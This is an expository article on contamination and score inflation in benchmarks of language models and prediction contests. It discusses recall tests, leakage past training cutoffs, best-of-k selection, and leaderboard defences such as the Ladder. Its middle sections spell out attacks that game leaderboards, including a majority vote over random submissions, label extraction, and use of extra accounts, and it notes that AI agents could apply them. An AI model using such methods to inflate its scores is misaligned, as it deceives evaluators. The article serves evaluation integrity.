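Another approach is to hide the clues that would let a model recognise the test. Busch and colleagues gave each model 1,000 molecules with their values in the prompt and asked it to predict the values of others. They removed information in six levels. The prompt either named the property, called it a "molecular property", or called it a "sample property" with no mention of chemistry. At every second level, they also reversed the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. At the last two levels, they replaced each character in the structures with another, which kept the pattern of branches and rings but made the molecules unrecognisable.

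To see which levels prevent recall, they applied the same changes to the boiling points, which the models had demonstrably stored. The table compares retention of the boiling points' second digit, pooled over all nine models, with the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the benchmarks.

| Level | Property name | Values | Structures | Boiling points: second digit retained | Solubility: correlation | Lipophilicity: correlation |
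|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | Original | Original | 87% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Exact | Rescaled | Original | 52% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 83% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Rescaled | Original | 27% | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Disguised | 18% | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Rescaled | Disguised | 13% | 0.93 | 0.35 |

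Hiding the property's name barely reduced recall, since the models could infer the property from the example values. Rescaling stopped recall in the weaker models, but some stronger ones recalled the published value and then converted it to the new scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash retained 56% at level 4. Only disguising the structures reduced recall to about chance. Even this may not always work, because *Molecular Déjà Vu* found that the strongest models sometimes recognised disguised structures when the original labels remained.

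Partial anonymization also fails for text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, dates and numbers from chief executives' opening statements to investors, but GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time.

If a score falls under blinding, the model was using something that the researchers removed, which may have been stored labels or legitimate knowledge of chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation for lipophilicity fell by half, but the digit test had found no retrieval on that benchmark. More likely, the model had learned how structure affects lipophilicity and could no longer apply that knowledge. Busch and colleagues recommend reading a collapse as a sign of "contamination or shallow heuristics", which goes further than their evidence supports, because a collapse can also occur when blinding stops the model from using knowledge that a chemist would want it to use.

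If the score holds up under blinding, the model can learn the task from the examples alone. It may still have recalled labels in the unblinded version, and the task may simply be easy. On solubility, a simple statistical method that only counts the characters in each structure reached a correlation of 0.89, and no fully blinded language model clearly beat it.

Blinding can also raise a score. On the computed energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.44 when the researchers removed all context, probably because the model had misleading expectations about the values. The test used only 150 molecules and two runs per setting, so smaller differences between levels of blinding may be noise. Researchers have also tested Claude models on shuffled sequences, which similarly remove what a model might recognise.

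### Comparing old values with recent ones

A model that relies on recall should do much better on values released before its training than on later ones. In NumLeak, Kotawala gave models only a month and asked how much the US stock market had returned above Treasury bills. Answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a correlation of 0.99 with the true figures, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point. For five less widely quoted series from the same data library, no model came that close more than 15% of the time. General financial knowledge would not explain such high accuracy on only one series.

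Kotawala then asked about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026. Opus 4.7 gave a number for only eight of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only three, but the correlations for those months were still 0.99 and 0.98. Kotawala interprets this as a sign of recall that ends where the training data end.

However, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, so 13 of the 14 months fall within Opus's training period and eight within Sonnet's. The test mostly compares months that many documents cover with months that few cover. Its results also depend on how the developer trained the model to respond when it lacks an answer. Three Anthropic models declined all 180 questions about invented financial series, while five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave numbers for 295 of 300.

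If accuracy drops sharply on labels that were not in the training data, recall probably contributed to the old score, but the new items may also be harder. Steady accuracy on a large sample of new labels is good evidence of skill. Steady accuracy on a "recent" sample that overlaps the training data may only show that the model memorized those values too.

Kotawala also tried to measure how far recall affects other answers. Sonnet's ratings of how optimistic the market was each month correlated at 0.74 with actual returns. After Kotawala subtracted the part that the model's recalled returns could explain, the correlation fell to 0.02. This drop doesn't establish that recall produced the correlation, because the recalled returns matched the true ones almost perfectly. Subtracting what they explain would have removed nearly all of the correlation whatever its cause, which is the same problem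 that Lopez-Lira and colleagues described.

Researchers can also check whether a model scores higher on well-known results than on obscure ones. Genentech's *Memorization analysis* found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on biological screens from highly cited papers, and that citations explained most of the difference in scores between older and newer screens. This is consistent with recall, though highly cited screens may also be cleaner or have stronger effects, which would make them easier to predict.

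The amount of reasoning affects all these tests, but the evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning strengthens or weakens the signs of recall. *Molecular Déjà Vu* flagged retrieval 89% more often at a higher reasoning setting than at the lowest, with the same molecules and prompt. In NumLeak, asking Sonnet to think step by step lowered the correlation between its answers and market returns from 0.98 to 0.78. NumLeak limited those answers to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have left too little room for useful reasoning. An audit should therefore use the same reasoning setting that produced the score it checks.

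### Why a training cutoff protects less than it seems

Testing on new labels requires knowing the model's training cutoff and when each label first became public in any form. A paper that a journal publishes in March may have been online as a preprint since October, so a model with a December cutoff could have trained on it. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, calls the cutoff "only a coarse proxy" for what a model contains. It excludes any question that opened before a model's cutoff, even if the answer came later, because the training data may already have contained relevant information.

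Stated training cutoffs are often imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with a declared cutoff of July 2024. The model's reliable knowledge of events ended in September 2023, and when asked, it gave its cutoff as September 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) traced such gaps between stated and measured cutoffs partly to web archives whose collection dates differ from the dates of the pages in them, and partly to faulty removal of duplicates. A measured cutoff earlier than the declared one is still not a safe dividing line, because it marks where knowledge becomes patchy, and a few later documents in the training data may contain test labels.

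Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model's stated cutoff date may cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and that later fine-tuning on users' preferences can add newer information. When they told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. But they note that it could have guessed, as the press had discussed the visit in October. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that this kind of fine-tuning extends a model's knowledge. The risk depends on the data, and fine-tuning a model on new laboratory measurements would add labels directly.

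Developers can also use the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, to give a model information without training it. The system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, covers export-control events after the model's cutoff.

Web search during the test is a larger source of leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The filters were set to return only pages from before each question opened, but for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had an old publication date but newer content, and others showed recent headlines in a sidebar.

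The researchers then gave a language model pages from Google for 93 questions where such a giveaway existed. They measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it.

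Filtering the results with a second model reduces leaks. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a filter caught 320 of 341 leaking results, so only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecasting model leaked. It also removed 577 clean ones. The 21 leaks that got through still matter because a single page can reveal an answer.

Paleka and colleagues suggest relying on the model's release date instead of its stated cutoff, because most developers do not change a model's parameters after release. A test would then use only labels that became public after that date, with web search switched off and the system prompt checked for newer information. Benchmarks built from findings published after the cutoff take a similar approach, but the cutoff is a less reliable date. Waiting for the release now adds little delay, because the gap between stated cutoffs and release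 dates has been shrinking.

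## How much can repeated submissions inflate a score?

Testing a model on labels published after its release prevents recall, but the developer can still make many attempts and report the best one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports a result selected this way for a language model specialised in biology. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, supplied RNA sequences it had never published. The model had to predict a measured property of some sequences and design new ones with a high value of that property. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for design.

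### The best of ten attempts

To see how much ten attempts help, suppose that GPT-Rosalind is exactly as good as the experts, so that each attempt is an independent draw from the same spread of scores as theirs. One attempt then misses the 95th percentile 95% of the time. All ten miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the best of ten passes it 40% of the time. The same reasoning gives the chance that the best of *k* attempts passes any percentile *p*, written as a fraction:

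$$1 - p^{k}$$

If a model has no advantage over the experts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts beats their 84th percentile is 82.5%. The median rank of its best score would be near their 93rd percentile. GPT-Rosalind's prediction result is slightly better than this, and its design result is slightly worse.

The calculation assumes that the model's attempts vary as much as the experts do. They may vary less, because ten runs of one model share knowledge and tendencies, while 57 people differ in training and talent. In that case, picking the best attempt would raise the score less. The table shows where a typical single attempt would stand if the best of ten landed at the reported percentiles and both sets of scores followed a bell curve.

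| Spread of the model's attempts | Typical attempt, prediction | Typical attempt, design |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 56th percentile | 31st percentile |
| Half the experts' | 81st percentile | 60th percentile |
| No spread at all | 95th percentile | 84th percentile |

So the reported result could come from a model that is about average among these experts at prediction, or from one close to the top.

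OpenAI does not explain how it chose the best submission, and the size of the selection effect depends on this. If Dyno scored all ten and OpenAI reported the highest, the score includes the full selection effect. But the model could have picked one of the ten without the hidden labels, for instance by checking each method on part of the training data. Any user could then repeat the procedure, and the score would contain no selection effect. One run may also have found a better method than the others. Its submission would do better on new sequences too, but a user without labels could not tell which one it was.

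The post also does not report how many tries each expert had or how many sequences Dyno scored. If each expert had one try, the comparison favours the model, and a fair version would compare the model's best of ten submissions with the best score among ten randomly drawn experts. The number of sequences matters because scores depend more on luck when there are few, so taking the best of ten raises the score more. The experts' 95th percentile is also imprecise, since only two or three of their 57 scores lie above it.

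In the same month, Anthropic reported results on what appears to be the same task in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the models had two hours of tool use. Dyno scored predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the sequences in exactly the right order. It scored each design attempt by the measured value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic ran every model eight times and compared its mean score with the human scores. Mythos Preview's mean passed the 90th percentile for prediction and the 75th for design, but did not pass the top human on either.

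A mean of eight attempts above the 90th percentile is stronger evidence than a best-of-ten at the 95th, because a mean does not rise with the number of attempts. If each attempt were drawn at random from a bell curve of expert scores, the mean of eight would pass the 90th percentile less than once in 1,000 tests. The two results still do not show which company's model is better, because OpenAI gave no mean.

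The design score takes a participant's best sequence, so proposing more sequences gives more chances of a lucky one. Since its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic has also reported the median of all the sequences a model designs. In September 2026, Anthropic noted that one of eight attempts by Claude Mythos 5.1 beat the top human at prediction. That attempt is weak evidence by itself, because if all eight came from the same distribution as the experts' scores, the model would still have the highest of the 65 scores 12% of the time (8/65). Anthropic did not count this as beating the top human because its benchmark uses the mean.

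### Attempts that build on earlier scores

Ten attempts without feedback can gain only from luck and selection, but a team that sees its scores can also learn from them. Anthropic tested this by giving each model eight reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and asking it to improve on those attempts. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 improved on every measure except the correlation over all sequences, which barely changed or fell. Anthropic suggests that the models concentrated on the most promising sequences and neglected the rest. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, including the overall correlation.

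Anthropic does not compare these results with the human scores, because the people saw no earlier attempts. With 24 hours of tool use instead of two, some models may have found better methods that would work equally well on new sequences, but some of the gain may be adaptive overfitting. Only a test on new sequences could show how much of the gain came from each.

Consider a test with 1,000 yes/no labels, like Dyno's second task for Anthropic, in which models predict whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Each attempt at that task allowed only one submission. As an extreme case, suppose instead that a team can submit as often as it likes and sees its percentage of correct answers each time. The team knows nothing about viruses and answers by tossing a coin.

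Each random submission gets 50% right on average. Its score varies with a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* labels, which is 1.6 percentage points here. The best of 100 such scores lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the team can report 54%. For *k* submissions, the gain over 50% is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

This gives 4.8 points for 100 submissions, a little above the true average of 4.0. The gain grows slowly because of the logarithm, and 1,000 submissions bring the best score only to about 55%.

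The team does much better by combining the submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a method that keeps the submissions scoring at least 50% and takes a majority vote among them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, uses a slightly stronger version:

1. Submit 100 random sets of answers and note each score.
2. Reverse every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%. If a set of answers was right 48.7% of the time, its opposite is right 51.3% of the time, so this step costs no extra submission.
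3. For each test item, count the 100 answers and take the majority as the final answer.

After step 2, every submission is at or above 50%, and the question is by how much. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The average submission is therefore above 50% by

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 1.26 points for 1,000 labels. For any one test item, the number of correct votes out of 100 then averages 51.3, with a standard deviation of 5. The average lies a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed, and a bell curve gives a 60% chance of being on the right side. The vote therefore scores about 60%. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the score is

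$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below *z*. The approximation on the right holds while *k* is much smaller than *n*. The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, where the gain from picking the best grows only with the square root of its logarithm.

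| Submissions | Best guess, 1,000 labels | Vote, 1,000 labels | Best guess, 10,000 labels | Vote, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 51% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 52% | 60% |

Zheng simulated the vote on 1,000 labels, and the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% from the formula.

On fresh data the vote scores 50%, because its answers for new items are still random. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 random labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. Their final submission scored much better on the leaderboard but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. The team did not need to know which items the leaderboard used. If scores are exact, a team can inflate its score further than with the vote by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls, which reveals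 all 1,000 labels in about 1,000 submissions.

An ordinary way of building a model can have a similar effect to submitting coin tosses. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, studied this for the DREAM contests in biology. They took brain scans from an Alzheimer's study and shuffled the patients' scores on a cognitive test, so that no measurement from the scans could predict them. They then fitted one simple model per measurement on the training data, submitted all 300 and built a combined model from the measurements that did best on the leaderboard. As they added more measurements, up to 30, the error on the leaderboard fell while the error on the final test set rose. A team that picks its inputs by their leaderboard scores is doing the same thing, even if it doesn't mean to cheat.

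### Why feedback breaks the usual error bound

If a team fixes all its submissions before it sees any score, a standard formula limits how far the scores can stray. As before, *R̂(f)* is the error on the *n* test items and *R(f)* the expected error. For *k* submissions fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt give the bound

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| > \varepsilon \ \text{for some } i\,\big] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

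The exponential term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* independent items can stray from its expected value. The factor *k* comes from adding up the risk for each submission. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for all the submissions at once:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points for one submission, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. It is more conservative than the bell-curve approximation behind the usual three-point margin for a single score. Under this bound, even thousands of submissions widen the margin by only a few points.

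The vote, the team's 101st submission, scored ten points too high, which exceeded the bound's margin of about 6.4. The bound did not apply because Hoeffding's inequality requires a submission to be independent of the labels used to score it, and the team built the vote from earlier scores, which depended on those labels.

Counting every submission the team might have sent repairs the bound. The vote depends only on whether each of the 100 scores was above or below half, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible votes. The team's random answers and its rule fix all of them before any score arrives. The formula therefore holds with *k* = 2¹⁰⁰, and the margin becomes 19 points, which covers the actual error of ten. Each bit of feedback widens the margin as much as doubling the number of submissions fixed in advance. An exact score on a test of 1,000 items can carry up to ten bits, so the bound soon becomes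 useless. To keep a leaderboard trustworthy, the organiser has to return less information.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm for this purpose, called the Ladder. It shows a team a new score only when the team has clearly improved. In terms of percentage correct, it works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example 2 points. The team has no displayed score yet.
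2. The team sends a submission, and the organiser computes its score without showing it.
3. If the score beats the team's displayed score by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it. A first submission always gets a displayed score.
4. Otherwise the organiser displays the old score again.

Suppose a team's displayed score is 64%. If its next submission scores 65.2%, the display stays at 64%, and the team learns only that it did not improve by more than 2 points. If the one after that scores 66.7%, the display changes to 66%.

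Every change raises the displayed score by at least one step, so with 2-point steps it can happen at most about 50 times, however many submissions the team sends. The organiser could describe the whole history by listing the few rounds in which the score rose and the new value each time. Few histories are possible, so the team could have sent relatively few different submissions, and the repaired bound stays small. With a well-chosen step size, the gap between the displayed score and the true score of the team's best submission is, with high probability, at most of the order of

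$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

This holds however the team chooses its submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √((log *k*)/*n*), even for submissions fixed in advance.

The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the team's best score so far, and gives no estimate for submissions that fail to improve on it. This restriction makes the guarantee possible. Other researchers had proved, under a standard assumption about hard computations, that no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than *n*² submissions chosen with feedback.

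In simulations with 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt attacked the Ladder with a version of the vote that combined only the submissions that had raised the displayed score. The attack inflated the score no more than expected from the best of *k* random guesses. They also used the Ladder to re-run a Kaggle contest that had little overfitting, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and only a few of the top ten entries changed places. So the Ladder does little harm to honest teams in a contest like that one.

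But the Ladder's guarantee is weak on small test sets. Zheng's rule of thumb, which leaves out constants and logarithms, is 1,000 labels for 10-point precision and a million for 1-point precision. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, Zheng's full formula requires about 18,000 labels for 10-point precision. These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better against the vote, but an organiser with 1,000 measured molecules can't rely on the theory alone.

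Chaibub Neto and colleagues found an attack that works when the leaderboard has few labels. The attacker submits one model per input variable and notes which one caused the last rise in the displayed score. That variable goes into every model of the next round, and the process repeats. They tried this on simulated data with 1,000 meaningless variables and only about 40 leaderboard labels. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the average squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. On new data it should have been close to 1, no better than always predicting the average. Adding random noise to the displayed score made the attack much harder. But a team can remove the noise by submitting the same predictions many times and averaging the scores, so the organiser also has to reject repeats.

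The step size is also hard to choose. Blum and Hardt proposed a version that sets it automatically, based on how much the new submission's item-by-item results differ from those of the best one so far. Zheng found that a team can get around this version by starting with half the answers "yes" and half "no", then swapping one "yes" and one "no" at a time. Because only two answers change, the automatic step shrinks to about 1.4 items. A swap that corrects both answers gains two items, which is more than the step, so the team learns that both changes were right.

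The Ladder is also weak when one team holds several accounts. It keeps a separate record for each account and always displays an account's first score. A team that opens a new account for every submission therefore sees every score, and the vote works just as it does on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng proved a bound on the Ladder's error for *M* accounts that grows with the cube root of *M* log *k*/*n*, so eight accounts roughly double the bound. Contests usually forbid extra accounts, but the organiser has to detect them. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the organiser doesn't need to know who owns an account.

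Showing ranks without scores does not solve the problem either. Zheng describes a team with two accounts that changes one answer at a time and submits from each account in turn. Whenever a change corrects an answer, one account overtakes the other, and the team keeps the change. By repeating this, the team can reach a perfect score.

### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, whose work inspired the Ladder, studied a more general form of the same problem. Scientists often reserve part of their data as a test set, called a holdout, and then consult it repeatedly while they revise their analysis. The reusable holdout limits what they learn from it by using an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the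 holdout labels. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the scientist needs new data. A scientist who doesn't overfit the training data can therefore test a very large number of models on the same holdout.

This method suits a research team better than a contest, because contestants send in only their predictions for the test items, so the organiser has no training score for comparison. According to Blum and Hardt, Dwork and colleagues also had an algorithm whose error depends mainly on the number of rounds of feedback, and that lesson does apply to contests. The vote needs only two rounds, the first with 100 submissions sent together and the second with one submission based on their scores. If the organiser scored the first 100 on half of the labels and the vote on the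 other half, the vote would get 50%. Returning scores in a few large batches, each on fresh labels, therefore protects better against inflated scores than returning them one at a time on the same labels.

### What the practical limits stop

Most contests use simpler rules than the Ladder. Blum and Hardt report that, besides keeping a private leaderboard, Kaggle mainly limited how often teams could submit and, to some extent, rounded the scores. The table shows what a team that only guesses could score by using the vote under different rules. Each contest has 1,000 yes/no labels.

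| Rules | Score from guessing |
|---|---|
| 100 submissions, exact scores | 60% |
| 100 submissions, scores rounded to whole percentages | about 60% |
| 5 submissions a day for 90 days, exact scores | 70% |
| 100 submissions scored on 400 labels, final score on all 1,000 | 56% |
| 100 submissions scored on 400 labels, final score on the other 600 | 50% |

**Daily caps** slow a team down, but inflation depends on the total number of submissions, and five a day for 90 days makes 450. Capping the total works better, since ten submissions bring a guesser only to about 53%. A team can get around either cap by using several accounts. Chaibub Neto and colleagues argue that caps also hinder honest teams by keeping them from refining their models. They suggest that with the Ladder, an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30, or 300 with added noise. They offer these figures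 as illustrations and recommend trying simulated attacks on a contest's own data before setting a limit.

Rounding scores to whole percentages makes it harder to find the labels one by one. On 1,000 labels, correcting one answer raises the score by 0.1 points, which doesn't show after rounding unless the score is at the edge of a rounding step. Rounding does little against the vote, because random submissions typically score more than a point away from 50%, and the team can discard those shown as exactly 50%.

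**Requiring a final choice of a few entries** limits how much selection on the private labels can inflate a score. Suppose a team has 100 models that make errors independently, each with a true accuracy of 65%, and the private set has 600 labels. If the organiser scored all 100 and counted the best, the team would gain almost five points from luck. If the team had to name two entries beforehand and the better one counted, it would gain about one point. Public leaderboard scores can still be inflated, and a team that trusts them may choose weaker entries. Its private score would still be a fair estimate of those entries' skill, but the team would rank lower than it could have.

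A private test set used once gives the strongest protection, because no earlier feedback depended on its labels. It works only if the organiser keeps those labels separate from the ones used for feedback. If the final score covers all the labels, as is usual on DrivenData, a guesser still keeps a six-point gain.

Even on an unused private set, the winner's score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many. If 50 teams each entered one model with a true accuracy of 65%, and the models' errors were independent, the best would score about 69% on 600 labels. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real entries tend to fail on the same items, as Blum and Hardt observed among the leading submissions in the Kaggle contest. Chaibub Neto and colleagues raise another risk, that teams may extract the public labels through repeated submissions and add them to their training data.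 This can also raise their private scores, by giving them information that other teams lacked. Once the organiser has published the private results, later developers can use them to choose their methods, so the same labels no longer protect against overfitting.

When a developer tests its own model, these limits apply only if whoever holds the labels imposes them. In the virus-shell task, Anthropic ran eight attempts per model in each of five settings. Each attempt could send its predictions to Dyno only once and could not revise them after seeing a score. Anthropic published the spread of all eight results, so readers can see the typical attempt as well as the best.

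## Do leaderboards get overfitted in practice?

In the worst case, a team that only guesses can score about 60% on a public leaderboard with 1,000 yes/no labels after 100 scored submissions. Most contestants have no reason to do this, since the guesses don't score well on the private labels, but many spend months tuning their methods to the public leaderboard. Two 2019 studies of machine learning found that such tuning had inflated scores only a little. People, not software agents, chose most of the submissions in the period these studies cover.

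### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle normally splits a contest's test set at random between the public and private leaderboards, and contestants don't know which items belong to which. They can fit their methods to quirks of the public labels but not the private ones, so the difference between a submission's two scores estimates its adaptive overfitting, though chance also affects the difference.

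*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by the share of correct answers, the two scores rose together. If contestants had mostly been fitting quirks of the public labels, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. In the four contests with the most submissions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions by public score differed by at most about one percentage point, and not always in the direction that overfitting would produce. One of the four, a speech recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public labels, yet its best submissions did slightly better on the private labels. On a yes/no test of that size, a single guesser with as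 many submissions could have reached about 99% on the public labels by majority vote.

A finer test did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap between public and private scores as large as the one observed. In three of the four contests, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submissions, as one would expect from mild overfitting. But with more than 100,000 labels, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

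Five of the 34 contests had average gaps of more than two points. In their appendix, Roelofs and colleagues trace most of these gaps to tiny test sets or non-random splits. One contest had 400 public and 100 private items. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated these contests as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, and suggested using at least 10,000 test items as protection.

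The outliers may be the more relevant cases for scientific prediction. Laboratory measurements are expensive, so a test set often has a few hundred or a few thousand labels, sometimes from a handful of patients or laboratories. The study also left out contests where the answer is a number, such as a solubility. It questions whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable, but Kaggle already limited daily submissions, so we can't tell from its contests what would happen without a limit.

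### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had been comparing image classifiers on it for almost a decade. Most developed their models on the same 50,000 labelled images they used to report results. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

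Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

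Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost more, because their designers had seen more results on the old test sets. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They then built three versions of the new test set, all correctly labelled, with average agreement of 73%, 85% and 93%. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the first version, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. So a small choice in cleaning the data changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than most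 tuning could. The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that inflated every model's original score by about the same amount. The Kaggle results make this less likely, because the public and private items there came from the same pool.

### Why the inflation was small

One explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models resemble each other, a quirk of the test set helps or hurts them all, so the top score owes less to luck.

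Similarity between models reduces leaderboard overfitting moderately. When models are equally accurate, the typical chance difference between their scores grows with the square root of how often they disagree. If they disagree 15% of the time instead of 38%, the gain from picking the best one shrinks by a little over a third. The size of the test set matters more. On 50,000 images, the best of 1,000 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, would score only about 0.6 points too high.

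Another explanation is that researchers mostly publish and build on models that beat the previous best, and ignore the rest. Blum and Hardt pointed out that such a community behaves much like their Ladder, which displays a new score only after a clear improvement. Recht and colleagues considered this explanation and a version of the similarity argument, and found little evidence to favour either.

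Both explanations depend on how people work. Mania and colleagues also examined two large automated searches on CIFAR-10, one over training settings and one over network designs, and found that the models stayed similar throughout. An agent that varies the settings of one kind of model probably gets the same protection against overfitting. The protection weakens if the agent writes a different program for each attempt or combines earlier submissions according to their scores.

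AI agents are less likely than people to ignore their failed attempts. People forget most of them, but an agent can log every score, which is the information the majority-vote attack needs. With 300 scored submissions, someone submitting random guesses could use this attack to reach about 67% accuracy on 1,000 yes/no labels. An organiser can withhold the scores of failed attempts by using the Ladder, which reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

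A Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, is an early example of semi-automatic tuning to a leaderboard. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team in first place on the public leaderboard said it had tuned its parameters this way. The curve of its public score has a sharp peak that does not appear on the private labels, and the team finished eighth. Eighth place among close to 2,000 participants still indicates a good method, but the public score overstated how good it was.

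### Extra accounts and private variants

The best-known violation of submission limits also involved ImageNet. In May 2015, *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported a record top-5 error of 4.58% for the Chinese company Baidu. Google had reported 4.82% and Microsoft 4.94%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among a model's five best guesses.

The ImageNet contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server, or about 48 over the period in question. ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times, including more than 40 submissions in five days. The organisers said the results might not be comparable with those of other teams, and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told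 AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

On a test set of 100,000 images, the best of 200 equally good, independent models with an error near 4.6% would appear about 0.18 percentage points better than it was, by chance alone. That is three quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. The gain would be smaller for variants of one system, because they resemble each other, but it could be larger if the team used the scores to guide its next designs. A gain of this size cannot explain the improvement from 6.66%, the best error in the 2014 contest, but it could have decided who held the record.

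Ten years later, a similar dispute arose over testing that the rules allowed. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It has no hidden labels, but choosing the best of several scores inflates the result in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that developers could withhold the scores of variants they did not release. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

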